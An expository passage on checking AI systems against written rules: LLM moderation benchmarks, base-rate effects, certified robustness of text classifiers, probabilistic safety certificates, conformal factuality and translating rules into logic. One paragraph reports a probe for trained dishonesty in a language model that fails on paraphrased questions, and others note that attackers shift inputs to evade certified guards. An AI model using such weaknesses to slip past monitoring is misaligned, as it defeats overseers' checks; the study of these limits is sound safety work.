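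Policies with exceptions are even harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 invented conversations with chatbots and asked which rules each one broke. The table shows how often two of the models identified the exact set.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and extra conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
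| Similar structure, but with fictional concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

A common mistake was to match a phrase in the conversation to a rule, as a word list would, without checking who had made the claim or whether the speaker was denying it. Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the answer key, because language models wrote the test and voted on the correct answers. Human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with those answers more than 90% of the time.

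Real posts are mostly simpler. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% unsafe. They then gave several models Bluesky's policy and more detailed rules from a company that supplies Bluesky's automatic labels.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
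| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

The models found far more of the unsafe posts than Bluesky's system did, but they also flagged harmless ones. These percentages are rough, since 2.7% of 1,000 posts is only 27. The reference labels came from the researchers, who are not professional moderators.

### Rewording, added detail and cost

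A filter should give the same verdicts when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor wording changes can alter decisions. Hu paraphrased the instructions for four small models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the model kept its tendency to block too much or approve too much.

That is a loose test, because a model's error rate can change a great deal without reversing the tendency. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" doesn't change the policy, but it reversed the tendency in four combinations.

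Majumdar and colleagues varied how much detail the policy contained. Between 95% and 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same, yet detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Both can be true when models flag few posts. For example, a drop from 10% to 5% can leave 95% of verdicts unchanged.

Defining reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt doesn't always help. When Chance and Chang tried it, F1 rose for four systems and fell for two. The models' explanations changed more than their decisions, and used the definitions' vocabulary whichever verdict the model gave. Adding a note that reclaimed language is not a violation raised the F1 of Google's ShieldGemma from 0.45 to 0.64. But the note also lowered the model's scores for derogatory posts, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. A platform that adds such a note would therefore miss more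 real abuse.

Applying a policy to every message is slow and expensive. In the Bluesky tests, Gemma 4 used the full policy to process about 49 posts with text and images per minute. At that speed, 10 million posts would take 142 days on the same hardware. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts. At that rate, 10 million posts would cost over $120,000.

OpenAI saves computing power by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the messages they flag to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

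### When violations are rare

Even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of the messages it blocks. Suppose 0.1% of 10 million messages break a rule, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 9,500 messages that break the rule and 99,900 that don't.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

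The filter blocks 109,400 messages, and only about 9% of these blocks are right. With π for the share of messages that break the rule, r for the share of violations caught and f for the share of harmless messages wrongly blocked, the general formula is:

Share of blocks that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the messages were violations, 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Test collections are often balanced this way, so a filter can look much better in tests than it does on a platform. Overall accuracy is no more informative, since it is 99.0% for this filter and 99.9% for one that blocks nothing.

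The filter stops 9,500 violations but makes 99,900 wrong blocks, so it does more good than harm only if the average violation is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a wrong block. That is plausible if the violations are death threats, but doubtful if they are mild rudeness.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless messages blocked. Suppose a slower filter with the same error rates reviews only the 109,400 blocked messages, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. It upholds the block on 9,025 violations and 999 harmless messages, so about 90% of the remaining blocks are right. As with the photo tagger and its person detector, the gain shrinks if both filters make mistakes on the same messages, such as quoted insults.

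The error rates in the example are also optimistic compared with current benchmark results. Hu tested 13 mostly small models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven collections. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmless items wrongly blocked | Harmful items wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
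| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% |

Hu also tested four models trained specially for moderation. On average, they wrongly blocked fewer items than the general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

With GPT-5.4 mini's error rates, fewer than 1% of blocks in the stream of 10 million messages would be correct. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because some of the collections deliberately include harmless items that look harmful. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the harmless ones, calculated from its precision and recall. More than half of its flags were correct because 2.7% of the posts were unsafe. If only 0.1% had been unsafe, about 4% of its flags would have been correct.

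Majumdar and colleagues also tested 1,000 harmless posts from verified organizations such as news media and universities. With the full policy, none of the models in their main comparison flagged any of the posts. Llama Guard 4, using its built-in policy, flagged 15%. No errors in 1,000 trials is a good result but still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 wrong blocks in the example.

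### Hate-speech law as decision steps

People who disagree about whether a post is hate speech may still agree on simpler questions about it. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, applied this idea to a European Union decision of 2008 that sets a minimum standard for national criminal laws. They reduced it to a short series of questions:

1. Is the post about a group of people, or about someone as a member of a group?
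2. Is the group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin?
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against them?

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "exactly when", the rule becomes:

Punishable(x) ↔ Group(x) ∧ Protected(x) ∧ (Hatred(x) ∨ Violence(x))

The researchers first tested their approach on 156 invented posts in German. Some laypeople read the German statute and judged the posts directly, and they agreed very little. Others answered step-by-step questions and agreed more, both with one another and with public prosecutors. The prosecutors had agreed well without the questions, relying on their training.

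On a larger collection of 1,000 posts, the questions worked less well. Kappa was between 0.52 and 0.70 for whether a post targeted a protected group and between 0.52 and 0.69 for whether it incited hatred or violence, but only between 0.33 and 0.43 for the final verdict. Much of the disagreement was over inciting hatred, where the two lay annotators reached a kappa of 0.11, compared with 0.56 for inciting violence.

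Kappa also tends to be low when one answer is rare, and only about 4% of these posts were punishable. If two people each mark 40 of 1,000 posts as punishable and have 16 in common, they agree on 95.2% of the posts, but their kappa is only 0.375.

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) draws a similar tree for the German law on incitement, which adds the condition that a statement could disturb the public peace. Its example is a call for violence against "German potatoes", a derogatory term for ethnic Germans. The statement meets the conditions on violence and on protected groups. The analysis still finds it not punishable, on the grounds that a majority population doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that the remaining condition requires. The tree's logic is trivial, but its result depends on this legal judgement about exclusion, which must come from outside the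 tree.

The legal tests for hate speech also vary by country. Under Dutch law as described in *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022), inciting hatred against people because of their gender counts as hate speech, but insulting them because of it does not. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), experts judged posts separately under the laws of three countries.

More explicit rules can help language models too. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) reports that concrete legal knowledge in the prompt made a model better at recognizing defamation offences under German criminal law. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%, and GPT-5.5's from 35.3% to 51.5%. But the researchers had already done much of the work by arranging the relevant parts of the policy for each question. On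 independent rules, this method lowered GPT-5.5's score slightly, from 54.0% to 47.8%.

Detailed platform rules still don't settle every case. When Gemma 4 labeled a Bluesky post rude and another model, Qwen 3.5, labeled it safe, Gemma's explanation tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen's the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases independently and agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of them.

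## Guarantees that hold when a text is reworded

Testing can't show that a filter will recognize an insult in every wording, because someone can always write another version. Classifiers that are almost perfect in tests sometimes fail when the wording changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a classifier meant to detect signs of trained dishonesty in a language model's internal activity. On the original questions, it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one at least 99.97% of the time. On paraphrased questions, it did so between 52% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

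Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested.

### Images and sentences

The approach comes from image recognition. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and changing each one by 1 makes no visible difference, so every image within that distance of a photo of a dog still shows the dog. A program called a verifier can therefore treat these images as one region and try to prove that the classifier outputs "dog" for all of them.

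Sentences have no such neighbourhood. "The airline cancelled my flight" and "The airline never cancelled my flight" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "They scrapped the 9:40" shares almost no words with the first sentence but can report the same event.

Researchers get around this with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. It is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A second network, often much smaller, then classifies the vector, and the verifier tries to prove properties of this second network.

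### Proving a constant verdict

Suppose the airline wants a classifier to recognize emails that report a cancellation. To keep the example small, the embedding produces only two numbers, x₁ and x₂.

| Sentence | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled my flight | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| They called off my flight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| My flight got scrapped | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The simplest region is a cube around one sentence's vector s, which contains every x that satisfies:

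|xⱼ − sⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j

The number ε sets the size of the cube. Alternatively, one can draw the smallest box around a sentence and its paraphrases:

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every coordinate j

minⱼ and maxⱼ are the smallest and largest values of coordinate j among the chosen sentences. In the example, the box runs from 0.6 to 0.8 in x₁ and from 0.2 to 0.5 in x₂.

Let the classifier be a tiny network that reports a cancellation when its score is above zero:

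h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

Bound propagation carries the limits of the box through the network, one layer at a time.

1. The smallest possible value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the largest is 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, so h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.4.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2.

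The score is positive everywhere in the box, so a few sums have settled the verdict for infinitely many vectors.

Bound propagation can also fail to prove a true result. If the network subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.2, the lower limit would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, even though the score would never fall below 0.1. The calculation combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = 0.8, and no single vector has both. An exact verifier avoids this by separately considering the cases where each "max" is zero and where it isn't. The number of cases can double with each added unit, so exact proofs become slow for large networks.

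### The embedding gap

Suppose the embedding places "The airline never cancelled my flight" at (0.7, 0.4). This point is inside the box, so the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly report a cancellation. If the embedding places "They scrapped the 9:40 and I slept at the gate" at (0.3, 0.9), the point is outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover this sentence even though it describes a cancellation.

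Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences. Most vectors in a region don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can invert the embedding to list the sentences that do fall inside. The proof shows that the classifier grounds the predicate the same way across the region, but not that the grounding is correct.

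The gap also makes the proof less useful. The airline can embed a new email and check whether it falls inside a verified box, but once it has the email, it could simply run the classifier. A proof is useful mainly as a guarantee about future emails, and for that the airline needs to know which wordings the box contains.

### Regions built from paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues used two collections of text to measure how much this matters. One has 6,800 questions and remarks. Half of them ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine, a question some laws would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical, for a chatbot that should avoid giving medical advice. A small network with 30 inputs classified about 94% of the test sentences correctly in each collection.

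The researchers compared cubes of two sizes with boxes around automatically generated variations of each sentence. For the robot questions, they generated variations by dropping, repeating or reordering words, or by making similar changes. For the medical questions, a language model called Polyjuice rewrote the sentences. The table shows the share of regions in which a verifier proved that the verdict was constant and correct. "Coverage" is the share of a larger set of automatically generated variations that fell inside any of the regions.

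| Region | Robot: proven | Robot: coverage | Medical: proven | Medical: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (ε = 0.005) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cubes (ε = 0.05) | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around variations | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

An exact verifier produced the proven shares in the two middle rows, and a weaker one based on bounds produced the others. The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost nothing. In the medical collection, only 10 of 11,209 variations fell inside one. The larger cubes are ten times as wide, which in 30 dimensions makes their volume 10³⁰ times as large, so they are much more likely to include a vector that the network misclassifies.

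Boxes around variations do better than cubes of similar volume because they are shaped to fit the sentences. But the coverage figures overstate how well the boxes perform, because they include regions where the verifier failed. The single box in the last row has the best coverage, although the verifier proved nothing for it.

Changing the training helped more. At each step, a program searched the boxes for the vectors that the network handled worst and trained the network on those. The proven share rose to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical ones, and accuracy fell by only about a point. With another verifier, the medical figure rose to 88%. Adding the variations to the training data worked less well, and for the medical boxes it lowered the proven share to 38%.

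In a further experiment, the researchers mixed typing errors, word changes and paraphrases from Vicuna, an open chatbot. The best networks now had proofs for 22% of the robot boxes and 73% of the medical ones. The verified boxes contained 22% and 71% of the variations, but the researchers seem to have drawn the boxes around largely the same variations. A box always contains the variations it was drawn around, so these figures are little evidence of how well the boxes would cover the wordings of real users.

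The check found few problems with opposite meanings. Only 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes, and none of the medical ones, were verified and also contained a variation of a sentence from the other class. One of these was "You a chump", a variation of "Are you a chump?" However, the check can find only variations that someone thought to generate.

The paraphrases were less reliable. Vicuna turned "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. When two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the robot collection, one found the label wrong for 20% and the other for 24%. If a box includes a mislabeled sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the system will classify that sentence wrongly.

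### Size limits and voting

Casadio and colleagues say the best verifiers can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, while language models have billions. They therefore propose verifying a small classifier and placing it in front of the language model, where it can redirect sensitive questions to a system with fixed answers. The proof then doesn't cover the language model or the embedding. Larger embedding models gave worse results in their tests. With one of 2.7 billion parameters, they verified only 25% of the medical boxes.

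Randomized smoothing works with larger models, including some with around a billion parameters. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, one can show with high confidence that no change within a set limit would overturn the vote. The changes are typically word substitutions from a list, and someone has to decide which ones preserve the meaning. Replacing "good" with "best", for example, can change whether one sentence follows from another.

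### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A developer can bound how often a system fails on rewordings drawn at random, rather than prove something about every rewording. This method tests real sentences on the whole system, so it works for models of any size and needs no region of vectors. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of requiring responses to be safe with probability at least 0.99 over a "distribution of harm-eliciting prompts". The developer draws prompts independently from this distribution, counts the safe responses, and calculates an interval for the true rate.

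The usual interval is the Clopper-Pearson interval. If none of n trials fails, its upper limit for the failure rate is:

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

Here α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true rate. With 300 prompts and α = 0.05, the limit is about 1.2%. Essentially the same calculation gave the 30,000 trials needed for the photo tagger.

Such certificates can also show that a system is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) sampled 300 prompts from a distribution of prompts meant to make models reveal private information. For each of the five models tested, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. Prompts that the method could not decide were counted as harmless, so the true shares may be higher.

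A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that one fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. When harmful answers are rare, ordinary sampling often finds none, so the lower bound is zero. Their program instead searches the tree of possible continuations, using patterns in the model's internal activity to find harmful branches.

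The probability of each branch is the product of its token probabilities. If the program finds separate harmful branches with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the model produces harmful text with a probability of at least 0.0004. This lower bound is certain rather than statistical, and a poor search can only make it too low. The bound can therefore reveal a danger, but a low bound doesn't show that the prompt is safe. The bound also depends on a classifier or a human moderator to decide what counts as harmful.

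Developers can also certify guards, which are language models that judge the safety of other models' answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds their average error. The bound covers a whole family of judges at once, so a developer can pick the best one after seeing the results. It holds only while the answering model, its instructions, its method of choosing tokens and the distribution of prompts stay the same. Developers need to recalculate the bound after any change that alters the certified distribution.

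Attackers deliberately change the distribution of inputs, so a certified rate has the same weakness as a guard's average error rate. Including known attacks in the distribution helps against those attacks, but the certificate still gives no information about how often people will use new ones.

### Dropping doubtful claims

Certificates measure a system's error rate without changing its answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead remove doubtful claims from an answer until everything left is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a chosen error rate. A claim counts as correct if it follows from a reference text, such as a set of Wikipedia pages.

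1. A program splits the model's answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by comparing it with other answers to the same question.
2. For each of n calibration questions, people check the claims. The program finds the lowest cut-off at which all the claims scoring above it are correct.
3. It sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
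4. For a new question, it drops every claim that does not score above this cut-off and merges the rest into an answer.

With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the program uses the 18th-lowest cut-off. The new question has its own, unknown cut-off. If the new question is the same kind of question as the other 19, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. There is therefore an 18/20, or 90%, chance that it is no higher than the 18th calibration cut-off, in which case every remaining claim is correct.

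The argument doesn't depend on how good the confidence scores are, because bad scores only make the program delete more claims. In tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of wholly correct answers from 30% to 80% for short biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

The 90% is an average over questions, so the error rate can still be high in one group, as with the photo tagger's average over people. A customer with an unusual problem may therefore have much less protection than average.

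Deleting claims can also damage an answer even when the remaining claims are true. Suppose a chatbot writes "You can ask for a refund. We pay only if the flight was cancelled." If the program drops the second sentence, the first remains true but misleads the customer. In a chain of reasoning, a conclusion can lose the steps that support it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by tracking which claims depend on which. However, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method assumes access to the true dependencies, which may not be available.

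### When calibration does not match use

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption fails if users ask different kinds of questions, if the developer replaces the model, or even if people phrase their questions differently, so the guarantee may not hold when a question is reworded.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the cut-off on claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of wholly correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones.

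Adding enough false claims to the calibration data let the program meet its target again, but it then deleted so much that many more answers were empty. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. Even without a mismatch, high targets produced many empty or uninformative answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured whether each answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. Larger models were not reliably better at scoring claims, and a small model trained to check whether one text follows from another did about as well with less than a hundredth of the computation.

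A developer could keep adjusting the cut-off while the system is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests methods for deciding when models, including GPT-5.4, should decline to answer, on runs of 30,000 questions that switch from one collection to another. Such adjustments depend on feedback about earlier answers, so some users may receive wrong answers before the system adapts.

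## Translating written rules into logic

A logical formula needs no recalibration when customers start to ask different questions, because its truth depends only on the facts of each case. But the written rule first has to be translated into a formula. When a machine does the translation, researchers call it autoformalization. The term dates from 2018 and originally meant turning mathematics into a form that proof-checking software accepts. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers and finds the same task in logic, planning and knowledge representation, often under other names.

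Autoformalization has been defined as automatically producing a well-formed expression that means the same as the original under a stated criterion. No program can apply such a criterion directly to English, so real systems use a check they can compute instead. A formula can pass this check and still have the wrong meaning. This matters for anything built on the translation, such as Amazon's checker for chatbot answers or formal policies for AI agents.

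### From a sentence to a formula

A translator, human or machine, has four things to do:

1. Choose the predicates and state what each one means.
2. Write a formula with them.
3. Check that the formula is well formed.
4. Check that it means what the sentence means.

The choice of predicates already limits what the formula can express. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, give the example "Every student passed some exam". With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", one can write it as:

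∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

Both are correct, but only the first can be combined with facts about which exam a student passed. Neither can express grades without further predicates. The airline's formula has the same kind of limit. Refund(x) is true or false of a booking, so no formula built from it can express "refund only what is owed", which requires amounts.

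A predicate's name has no effect on the logic, so the meaning of Cancelled(x) has to come from a separate label, such as "the flight on booking x never took off". Brunello and colleagues note that most systems output only the formula and leave these labels implicit. Whoever grounds the predicate then has to guess whether a flight that took off and turned back counts as cancelled.

### A grammar inside a proof assistant

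One way to write the formula is to compute it from the sentence's grammar, as Montague did. Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, built such a translator inside Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their lexicon gives each word a grammatical type and a meaning. The type specifies what the word can combine with and on which side. For "four is even", the translation goes as follows:

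1. "Four" is a noun phrase and stands for the number 4.
2. "Even" is an adjective and stands for the predicate Even.
3. "Is" needs an adjective on its right and a noun phrase on its left. Its meaning is a function that applies the adjective's predicate to the noun phrase's object.
4. "Is" combines with "even", and the result combines with "four" to give the formula Even(4).

Lean searches for a derivation of this kind and keeps it, so anyone can look up how the program interpreted each word. Users still have to trust the grammar rules and the lexicon. Lean checks that a word's meaning has the right type, but it would accept an entry that defined "monotone" as true of every function. A reviewer could find that error by reading the lexicon.

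Gordon and Matskevich tried the method on ten textbook statements about sorting programs. Seven had an English version in the book, and the researchers used four of these unchanged and reworded three. For example, "insertion sort makes a list sorted" became "sort sorts any list of naturals". They wrote their own English for the three statements that had no English version. After they added the necessary words to the lexicon, the method produced correct formulas for all ten sentences.

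Ten sentences about sorting cover much less language than a company's rulebook. A word or construction missing from the lexicon can't be translated, so the airline would need entries for "refund", "customer" and "only if" before it could start.

Ambiguous sentences, such as "a supervisor must approve every refund", can have several derivations. Gordon and Matskevich suggest either searching for every derivation and asking the writer to reword the sentence, or preferring the most common reading, in which the first quantifier usually applies to the whole sentence. Under that reading, one supervisor would have to approve all refunds, which is probably not what the airline meant.

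### Language models as translators

Most recent work uses language models because they accept any sentence, including those with new words or spelling mistakes. Gordon and Matskevich consider them unsuitable for verification. They argue that nothing guarantees a sensible translation, that the model leaves no trail of evidence for it, and that nobody can precisely correct how the model interprets a single word.

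| | Grammar in a proof assistant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Sentences its lexicon and grammar cover | Any sentence |
| Unknown word | No formula | A guess |
| Evidence for the translation | A derivation that a program can check | None that a program can check |
| Correcting one word | Edit its entry | Change the prompt or retrain, with possible side effects |

The grammar produces nothing when a safety rule contains an unknown word, so the rule's author knows that it still needs translating. This is an advantage over a language model, which can produce a wrong formula that looks just like a right one.

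### Until and weak until

Rules about the order of events are especially easy to mistranslate. Suppose the airline tells its system to "hold the refund until a supervisor approves it". Linear temporal logic offers two translations:

¬Pay U Approve

¬Pay W Approve

Both formulas forbid the airline from paying before the supervisor approves. They differ if the supervisor never responds and the airline never pays. The first uses U, the ordinary "until", which requires approval to come eventually, so it is false in that case. The second uses W, or "weak until", which has no such requirement, so it is true.

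Each reading is defensible. A manager who wants to prevent unauthorized payments probably means the second, while a customer waiting for her money would insist on the first. The choice also affects enforcement. The second formula is a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by blocking payments that lack approval. The monitor cannot enforce the first by blocking actions, because no program can make a supervisor approve a refund.

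### Valid syntax and right meaning

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how often translations into temporal logic are correct. They used nearly 219,000 requirements with reference formulas, from 13 fields including medical devices, aerospace and home automation. In their system, a language model with three billion parameters first writes stylized English such as "always, if p, then eventually, q". A fixed program that cannot introduce errors then converts this text into logic, and another program rejects formulas that are contradictory or true in every run.

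The table compares their system with general language models, which saw five examples first, and with an older specialized system.

| System | Valid syntax | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.6% | 12.9% |
| NL2TL | 58.7% | 6.8% |

The general models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the gap between valid syntax and correct meaning is large for every system. Constrained decoding, which masks illegal tokens, helped mainly with syntax. Without it, valid syntax fell from 93.7% to 86.8%, but correct meaning only from 27.8% to 25.3%. Leaving out the written definitions of the predicates lowered correct meaning more, to 19.3%.

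Quansah and Bonnah report that 71.6% of their system's errors passed the checks for contradictions and trivial formulas. Their overall rates imply a higher share, about 81%, since 86.2% of all outputs passed and 27.8% were right. In a sample of 100 errors that passed, 41% had the wrong logical scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). Another 28% confused similar operators such as U and W. Some of the sampled errors may be defensible readings, because the test counts a formula as wrong whenever it differs from the single reference.

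Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. *Safe Autoformalization*, an Amazon Web Services paper by Acar and Goldweber (2026), cites over 95% accuracy for NL2TL in the system's original 2023 study. NL2TL scored 6.8% in the test by Quansah and Bonnah, who point out that it was designed for simpler commands.

Accuracy figures are harder to interpret for first-order logic. Two correct translations may use different predicates, so comparing formulas directly can mark a good one as wrong. Brunello and colleagues found no study that explicitly evaluates the choice of predicates. Instead of comparing formulas, many researchers translate an argument's premises and conclusion and test whether a prover returns the right answer. A translator can pass this test with wrong formulas. For example, if it writes Delayed for "cancelled" throughout the argument "All cancelled flights qualify for a refund,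 flight 12 was cancelled, so flight 12 qualifies," the prover still correctly finds the argument valid.

The reference formulas can be unreliable too. Language models wrote both the sentences and the formulas for the 28,000 pairs in the MALLS collection, although experts wrote the roughly 3,800 formulas in another collection, FOLIO. Translations of mathematics usually use the richer language of a proof assistant, and Acar and Goldweber cite accuracy of up to 45.1% on undergraduate statements in a 2025 benchmark.

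### Translating the formula back into words

The 2023 system nl2spec was an early attempt to catch wrong meanings. Acar and Goldweber describe how it matches parts of the sentence with parts of a temporal-logic formula, so the user can correct the translation step by step. In the supervisor example, the user could correct only the translation of "until". But she would have to notice the mistake first, which takes some knowledge of temporal logic.

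A round-trip check doesn't need a user who reads formulas:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula, F₁.
2. It translates F₁ back into words.
3. It translates those words into a second formula, F₂.
4. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and truth values can be true together, tests whether F₁ and F₂ are equivalent.

If they are not, at least one of the three translations went wrong. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) identify the faulty translation and repair only that one.

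The check can miss an error in the first translation. Suppose the model turns "refund a customer only if the flight was cancelled" into Cancelled(x) → Refund(x). Back in English, this becomes "if the flight was cancelled, refund the customer", which the model correctly translates into the same formula, so F₁ and F₂ agree even though both are wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that round trips are not always a reliable sign of a correct first translation. Its method adapts the idea by checking coverage clause by clause in both directions.

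### A test on a hemodialysis machine

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applied several of these checks to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements using a fixed list of 85 variables, and all 64 formulas passed the round-trip check. For a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 of 144 formulas passed at first, and the other nine passed after one round of repair.

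The solver also checked whether the requirements were consistent with one another, but this was a weak test of meaning. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each requirement, including one that reversed what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. When they inserted these one at a time, all 64 sets remained consistent. Comparing each faulty formula with the original exposed 63 of the 64 faults, but a new translation has no trusted original to compare it with.

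Another check found a problem with how two requirements fit together. One requires the fluid's conductivity to stay between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre. The other requires the machine to go into bypass mode if the conductivity leaves that range. An engineer would read the first as a target and the second as the response when the machine misses it. But when the requirements are translated into formulas that must all be true at once, the conductivity can never leave the range, so the second requirement never applies. The solver flagged the second as redundant, and Hall and Eiers leave it to an engineer to decide what is wrong.

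### Using disagreement to find ambiguity

A language model can translate the same sentence differently each time, and these differences help to find ambiguous rules. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each requirement five times, independently and with random variation, and used the solver to compare the results. When two formulas differ, the solver returns a situation in which one is true and the other false. For a fluid temperature of "33 to 40°C", it returns exactly 33°C or 40°C, because some translations included the endpoints and others didn't.

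The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of them set the amount of air that triggers an alarm, at 0.2 mL for blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so the limit at exactly 200 mL/min is unclear. The language model then used the solver's examples to rewrite all 12 until the five translations of each agreed. The table gives shortened versions of four requirements.

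| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| For flows of 200 to 400 mL/min, the air limit is 0.3 mL | For flows above 200 and up to 400 mL/min, it is 0.3 mL |
| If the fluid concentration is incorrect, the dialyzer is bypassed | Bypass mode is activated and the dialyzer is disconnected from the fluid |
| The blood pump cannot be started anymore | It cannot be started or kept running |
| The pump doses anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | It doses at exactly the set rate |

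The first revision resolves an ambiguity about the boundary, but the third adds a duty to stop a pump that is already running, and the fourth removes the option of dosing by volume. The manufacturer may have wanted these changes, but the solver can only confirm that the new wording leads to one formula. Hall and Eiers therefore return the rewritten requirements to a person for review, and say that their checks do not directly measure how faithful the requirements are to what the author meant.

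Agreement among five translations is also weak evidence that a rule is clear. If the model picks the less common of two readings 10% of the time, all five translations will agree about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the ambiguity will go unnoticed. If the model always misreads a sentence in the same way, more translations won't reveal the error.

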